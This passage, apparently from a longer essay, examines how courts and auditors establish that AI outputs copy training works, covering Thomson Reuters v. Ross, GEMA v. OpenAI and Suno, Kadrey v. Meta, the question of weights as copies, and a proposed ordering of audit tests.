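| Chat logs | What users received | Depends on the matching rule | The company's records | Missing chats and answers that used a search |

Several of these methods aim to show that the developer used the work, which has often been easy to establish in court because developers admitted it or their own records showed it. Proof of training also doesn't lower the standard for proving the rest of a claim. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a California court dismissed the theory that every output of a model is an infringing derivative of the books it trained on. The Ninth Circuit once required less similarity when plaintiffs had strong proof of access, but it abandoned that rule in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020).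 Most remaining disputes are about whether a particular text came from a particular work, and judges have settled some of them with quite simple comparisons.

### A third text for comparison

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of US court opinions. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in each opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that wanted to compete with Westlaw, trained a legal search engine on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's drafters used thousands of headnotes to write the questions.

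Proving this copying was awkward because Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's own language, and anyone may copy a court's opinion. A memo question that resembles a headnote might only resemble the opinion behind both. Judge Stephanos Bibas, who heard the case in the Delaware district court, therefore compared three texts at a time. An invented example shows the idea:

- **Opinion:** "The motion reached us after the thirty days had run. That a clerk mislaid it does not give us authority we otherwise lack."
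- **Headnote:** "Court lacks power to hear a late-filed motion, even where the delay was the clerk's fault."
- **Memo question:** "Does a court lack power to hear a late-filed motion even where the delay was the clerk's fault?"

The question shares a run of 14 words with the headnote and no two consecutive words with the opinion. Both texts state the same rule, so the rule can't explain the difference.

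Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes whose memo questions looked much like the headnote and quite unlike the opinion. Bibas reviewed them and concluded that for 2,243, or 79 percent, no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. The other 587 didn't meet that very high standard, but the drafters may still have copied them.

Ross appealed, and the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters on September 29, 2026. The panel held that the headnotes are original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair. It neither approved nor rejected the three-way comparison, because Ross no longer disputed the copying. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) described the method in a footnote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*.

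The ruling on originality matters for the method because closeness to the plaintiff's text proves infringement only if that text is protected. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Merger could easily apply to a short, accurate statement of a legal rule. If the criticism is right, the comparison would show copying of text that anyone may use, as the invented phone listings did in *Feist*.

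The decision is less useful for studying outputs than some reactions to it suggest. Ross's program only returned passages from existing opinions, so the court had no generated text to compare with anything. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that companies such as OpenAI should take the decision as a warning, which may be right about training.

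Bibas's design is easy to apply to generated text. For a news article, the third text could be the press release or agency report that every newspaper used. For the scroll novel, it would be an ordinary history of the excavations. Output C should be as close to the history as to the novel, and output A much closer to the novel. Output B would have to be compared by its details instead of its words, and a history is unlikely to mention the eggs or the dog.

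### Nine songs in Munich

A German court has directly addressed whether AI output could match existing text by coincidence. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) found mostly for GEMA in its judgment of November 11, 2025, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*.

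GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT plain questions, such as what a named song's lyrics were or how its first verse went. They put some of the questions to custom versions of the chatbot, which they had set up with search off and an instruction describing it as an expert who knows all lyrics and can reproduce them correctly. OpenAI didn't dispute that it had trained on the songs. It argued that the lawyers had provoked the answers, and that an output drawn partly at random should not face the same test as a human who writes a text someone else has already written.

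To show how a user can provoke a match, OpenAI gave the chatbot 13 riddles and told it to join the answers, which spelled out lines from two of the songs. One riddle asked for six times six, and another asked for the surname of Manuel, the goalkeeper who won the 2014 World Cup with Germany (Neuer, which also means "new"). The court thought this helped GEMA, because OpenAI's elaborate steering looked nothing like a request for a song's lyrics. The riddles show how a prompt can supply the text that later appears in the output, whereas GEMA's questions gave only a song's title and the parts GEMA wanted.

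The court then ruled out chance because of the length and complexity of the lyrics, citing Cooper and Grimmelmann. It also rejected independent creation, because the songs were in the training data, the model had stored them, and simple questions brought them out. The matches it relied on included a 25-word refrain and a 15-word passage over four lines that all begin with the same word, both shorter than the 37 or so words that researchers usually require.

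The 15-word match is better evidence of memorization than its length suggests. The repeated word is the song's title, which was already in the user's question, so only 11 words need explaining. If each had a one in four chance of matching, all 11 would match by accident about once in four million attempts. The user had also asked for this particular song, so there was only one place to look for a match, whereas comparing a story with a novel offers millions.

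When the training data is unknown, the court suggested that experts could look at the probability the model assigns to each word, since a model assigns very high probability to text it has memorized. This evidence is weaker because a model also assigns high probability to proverbs, licences and anything else that is easy to predict. If an expert relied on probability alone, the error rate would be unknown, as it is for membership inference.

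German law also made the comparison easier for GEMA. The court asked whether the original elements of the lyrics were recognizable in the output and discounted the invented verses that ChatGPT had mixed in. An American jury that judged the overall impression of the two texts might give those verses more weight.

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the appeal as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that it was still undecided on July 31, 2026. There seems to have been no ruling since. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges saw no need to consult the EU's Court of Justice and pointed to a Hungarian case, C-250/25, that should clarify the same questions.

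On July 31 the same court ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, which makes a song generator. The evidence was less clear-cut. In LG München I (2026), the judges record that GEMA's side entered the original lyrics, a style and the title, and repeated identical prompts until it had enough recordings to choose from. It entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan". Suno produces two recordings per prompt, so the 338 prompts for six songs would have given 676 recordings. GEMA told the court that the other outputs also infringed and that it had chosen the most striking example for each song.

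An opponent would want to hear all 676 recordings. If nearly all of them reproduced the melody, the examples are representative and support a strong inference. If only the best few did, the result reflects the search more than what an ordinary user would hear. The judgment is also not final.

### Summaries of novels

Judge Stein's ruling of October 27, 2025 considered more than shared wording. He refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the authors' claim over outputs. He compared *A Game of Thrones* with a detailed summary by ChatGPT and found that a more discerning observer could easily call them substantially similar, because the summary kept the novel's tone and feel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes". The authors had also submitted ChatGPT's outline for an alternative sequel to *A Clash of Kings*, another of Martin's novels.

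The Second Circuit had already ruled in this direction in *Twin Peaks Productions v. Publications International* (1993), holding that a book retelling episodes of the television series in detail infringed. Stein had treated news summaries differently in April 2025, when he dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over bullet-point summaries of its articles, finding them too different from the originals in style, tone, length and sentence structure. The two rulings follow the distinction between thick and thin protection, since the events in an investigative report are facts, while Martin invented the events in Westeros.

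The October ruling gives plaintiffs only limited support. At that stage a judge decides only whether a claim is plausible enough to go forward, and Stein left fair use for later. He had no expert comparison, no unrelated summaries to act as decoys, and no figure for how often ChatGPT writes summaries this detailed for ordinary users.

The motions for summary judgment raise the same issue on a full record and were still pending in late October 2026. OpenAI defends the summaries partly by pointing out that similar ones are free online.

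OpenAI's point about free summaries is relevant to the market for the books, and therefore to fair use. It does not rebut a claim of similarity, because a fan site that retells a novel in detail may also infringe. The Munich court rejected a similar argument about lyrics that were already free online, saying it knew of no principle that lets one party exploit a work because someone else already does.

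An expert on memorization can add little to a claim about plot summaries, because ChatGPT's summary would read the same whether it learned the plot from the novel, a study guide or fan pages. The useful evidence is how much of the invented plot a typical summary retells, how often users get such summaries, and whether they replace sales.

### Fifty words from Llama

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, which Judge Vince Chhabria decided in June 2025, the evidence about Llama's outputs favored Meta over the authors suing it. Meta's expert used prompts designed to force training text out of Llama and couldn't get more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book. The plaintiffs' expert did no better. Chhabria concluded that Llama could not generate "enough text from the plaintiffs' books to matter", so its outputs didn't threaten sales by reproducing the books. He ruled for Meta on fair use, but stressed that the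 plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of other harm to their market.

The finding is consistent with the extraction tests, in which Llama 3.1 70B reproduced almost nothing of the lead plaintiff's *Sandman Slim*. The same model had memorized nearly a third of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another of the plaintiffs, but much of that text is too improbable to appear in practice. The experts in court examined what Llama outputs and were probably right about that, but they didn't establish how much of the books its weights contain.

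In Munich, 15 words were enough for infringement. The courts were deciding different questions, since Chhabria weighed harm to book sales and the German judges looked for protected parts of short songs. Still, a developer that advertises a 50-word limit on copied text has not shown that its outputs are lawful.

### When weights count as a copy

The Munich court also held that the model itself contains copies of the songs. It compared the weights to an MP3 file, which is still a copy even though it discards part of the sound, and to a kind of JPEG image whose data is scattered through the file. The court said GEMA didn't have to show where in the weights a lyric is stored. The same month, an English court reached the opposite result about an image generator in Getty Images' case against Stability AI.

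No US court has decided whether a model can contain a copy of a work, according to Lemley and Cooper (2026) in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. They think US courts will most likely take a functional approach and find a copy of a particular work in a model only if that work is straightforward to extract in the outputs. They find this unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. The US Copyright Office has taken a broader view, reasoning that weights are stored in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper point out that the Office cites no case for this.

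If the weights of a model that anyone can download contain a copy of a novel, making the model infringes copyright, and so does each download, unless fair use or another defence applies. This is true even if nobody ever asks the model for the novel.

The article discloses that Lemley worked for defendants in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and that he had no clients as of July 2026. A test that requires easy extraction would suit most developers. But Lemley and Cooper also ran the experiments that extracted nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama, a result unfavourable to defendants.

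The legal tests differ in practice only for some works. GEMA's lyrics came out in answer to a single question, so they would count as copies under either test. The *Harry Potter* book that Llama 3.1 70B reproduced from six tokens probably would too. The tests give different results for *The Da Vinci Code*. The same model has memorized about two-thirds of it, but only about an eighth comes out word for word in a realistic number of tries. The Munich judges said a stored text can be a copy even if it is hard to make perceptible and doing so would require full access to the weights. By that reasoning, all of the memorized text should count, whereas Lemley and Cooper's test would exclude most of it.

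"Straightforward" extraction also has no set threshold. A court would have to decide how many attempts are too many, and whether extraction still counts as straightforward when the user already has half the book and types it in as a prompt.

### What an auditor can run

A litigant gets evidence through discovery, one disputed request at a time. An auditor given access by a developer or regulator could examine the training data, weights and logs together, which would make several rebuttals in the table much weaker.

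An auditor who has the training data can search it for the dog. If the data includes the novel's file, that proves access. If the file is missing but the data includes three reviews that mention the dog, output B probably came from the reviews. An outsider who can only test the model can't tell these cases apart. The auditor can also count near-copies that differ by a few words. These add to memorization, but a search for exact text misses them.

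An auditor who has the weights can compute exact probabilities for a commercial model, which outsiders can usually do only for open models. The auditor can also test the version from before the developer trained the model to refuse. The version of Llama 3.1 405B without assistant training produced far more book text than the assistant version did, so testing only the chatbot would have been badly misleading. With saved checkpoints, the auditor can make the before-and-after estimate for the commercial model without retraining it.

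With the logs, the auditor can rule out a web search, then repeat the user's request 1,000 times to estimate how often the model reproduces the copied passage. If it never does, the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, which could still mean many copies if the request is common.

Before the next training run, an auditor could arrange for the developer to write 2,000 short passages, insert a random half of them into the training data and hold back the rest. A court can't order this after the model has been trained. Running every audit test on both sets would show how often each test flags held-back passages by mistake and how often it misses inserted ones. Researchers did something close to this in the Hubble models, at much smaller scale. It would cost a developer very little, and it would give an expert the known error rate that courts consider under *Daubert*.

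European rules are less specific. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, has a chapter on copyright. Developers that sign it promise to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also promise to forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to warn users in the documentation. The commitment applies whether the developer puts the model in its own product or supplies it to another company. Signatories must also name a contact for rights holders' complaints. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and Meta declined.

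The code sets no minimum match length, no set of test prompts and no acceptable rate. A developer could filter out only matching runs of 50 tokens or more and reasonably claim to have a safeguard, even though the filter would miss the 15-word passage from the Munich case. The code's wording on infringing reproduction is broad enough to cover retellings, but it doesn't require developers to measure them.

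The EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, also requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained on. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, can demand access to a model when it doubts that a developer is complying. But the Act's preamble says the Office should not check training data work by work, so a novelist who wants to know whether one book was used will have to find out another way.

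### An order of tests

Some tests are worth running only after others have excluded a cheaper explanation. For a disputed output and a suspected source, a sensible order would be:

1. **Write down the terms.** Before any test, the auditor records the question, the minimum match length and the number of outputs that somebody looked at before choosing this one.
2. **Read the conversation.** Remove any wording that the user typed or a search returned.
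3. **Search the training data.** Look up each remaining run of words, exactly and with small changes, and list every document that contains it. A run in one document points to that document, and a run in 60,000 points to none.
4. **Calibrate the overlap by length.** Compare the output with the suspected work and with similar works the model can't have seen.
5. **Test the whole work.** Run the prefix test from beginning to end, with a newer book by the same author as the control, and then repeat the user's own request many times.
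6. **Compare three texts.** Set aside facts and stock scenes, then check whether the remaining details are closer to the work than to any source both could have used.
7. **Ask a model without the work.** An earlier release from before publication is the cheapest. Retraining is a last resort.
8. **Ask blinded readers,** with decoys.

Calibration needs some explanation, because no single number of words suits every comparison. Suppose an output has m words, the text searched has n, and two unrelated passages agree at any given word with probability p. The longest run that chance alone should produce is roughly:

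> longest chance run ≈ log(m × n) ÷ log(1 ÷ p)

If p is one in ten, a 5,000-word story and a 100,000-word novel should share a run of about nine words by chance. If the same story is searched against a large training set of 4.6 trillion tokens, or about 3.5 trillion words, the expected run rises to 16 words. A 12-word match is therefore suspicious if somebody named the novel before searching, but unremarkable if a program found it by searching the whole training set. Output A has only 45 words, so it should share a run of about seven words with the novel by chance, but it shares runs of 11 and ten words from one paragraph.

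The value of one in ten for p is an assumption, and real text varies too much for any fixed p to be safe in a report that a lawyer will challenge. The unseen works provide a measured benchmark instead. If the auditor compares the output with 300 newer novels in the same genre and the longest accidental match is nine words, the benchmark is nine words, whatever the formula gives.

The examination of Output A could end early. Once the logs exclude a search and the training data contains the novel but no quotation from that paragraph, tests of the weights would only confirm what is already clear. The examination of Output C would end at the sixth step at the latest, because nothing would remain after the facts are removed.

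Output B takes the most work. The word searches find nothing, and the prefix test can show only that the model has stored the scene. The auditor has to list the cap, the supper and the dog, look for them in reviews, and measure how often a model trained before the novel came out writes anything similar. The reader test comes last because its decoys depend on these results. If older models put a sooty dog in one scene in ten, some decoys should have one too, and readers who still rate output B far above the decoys have noticed something other than the dog.
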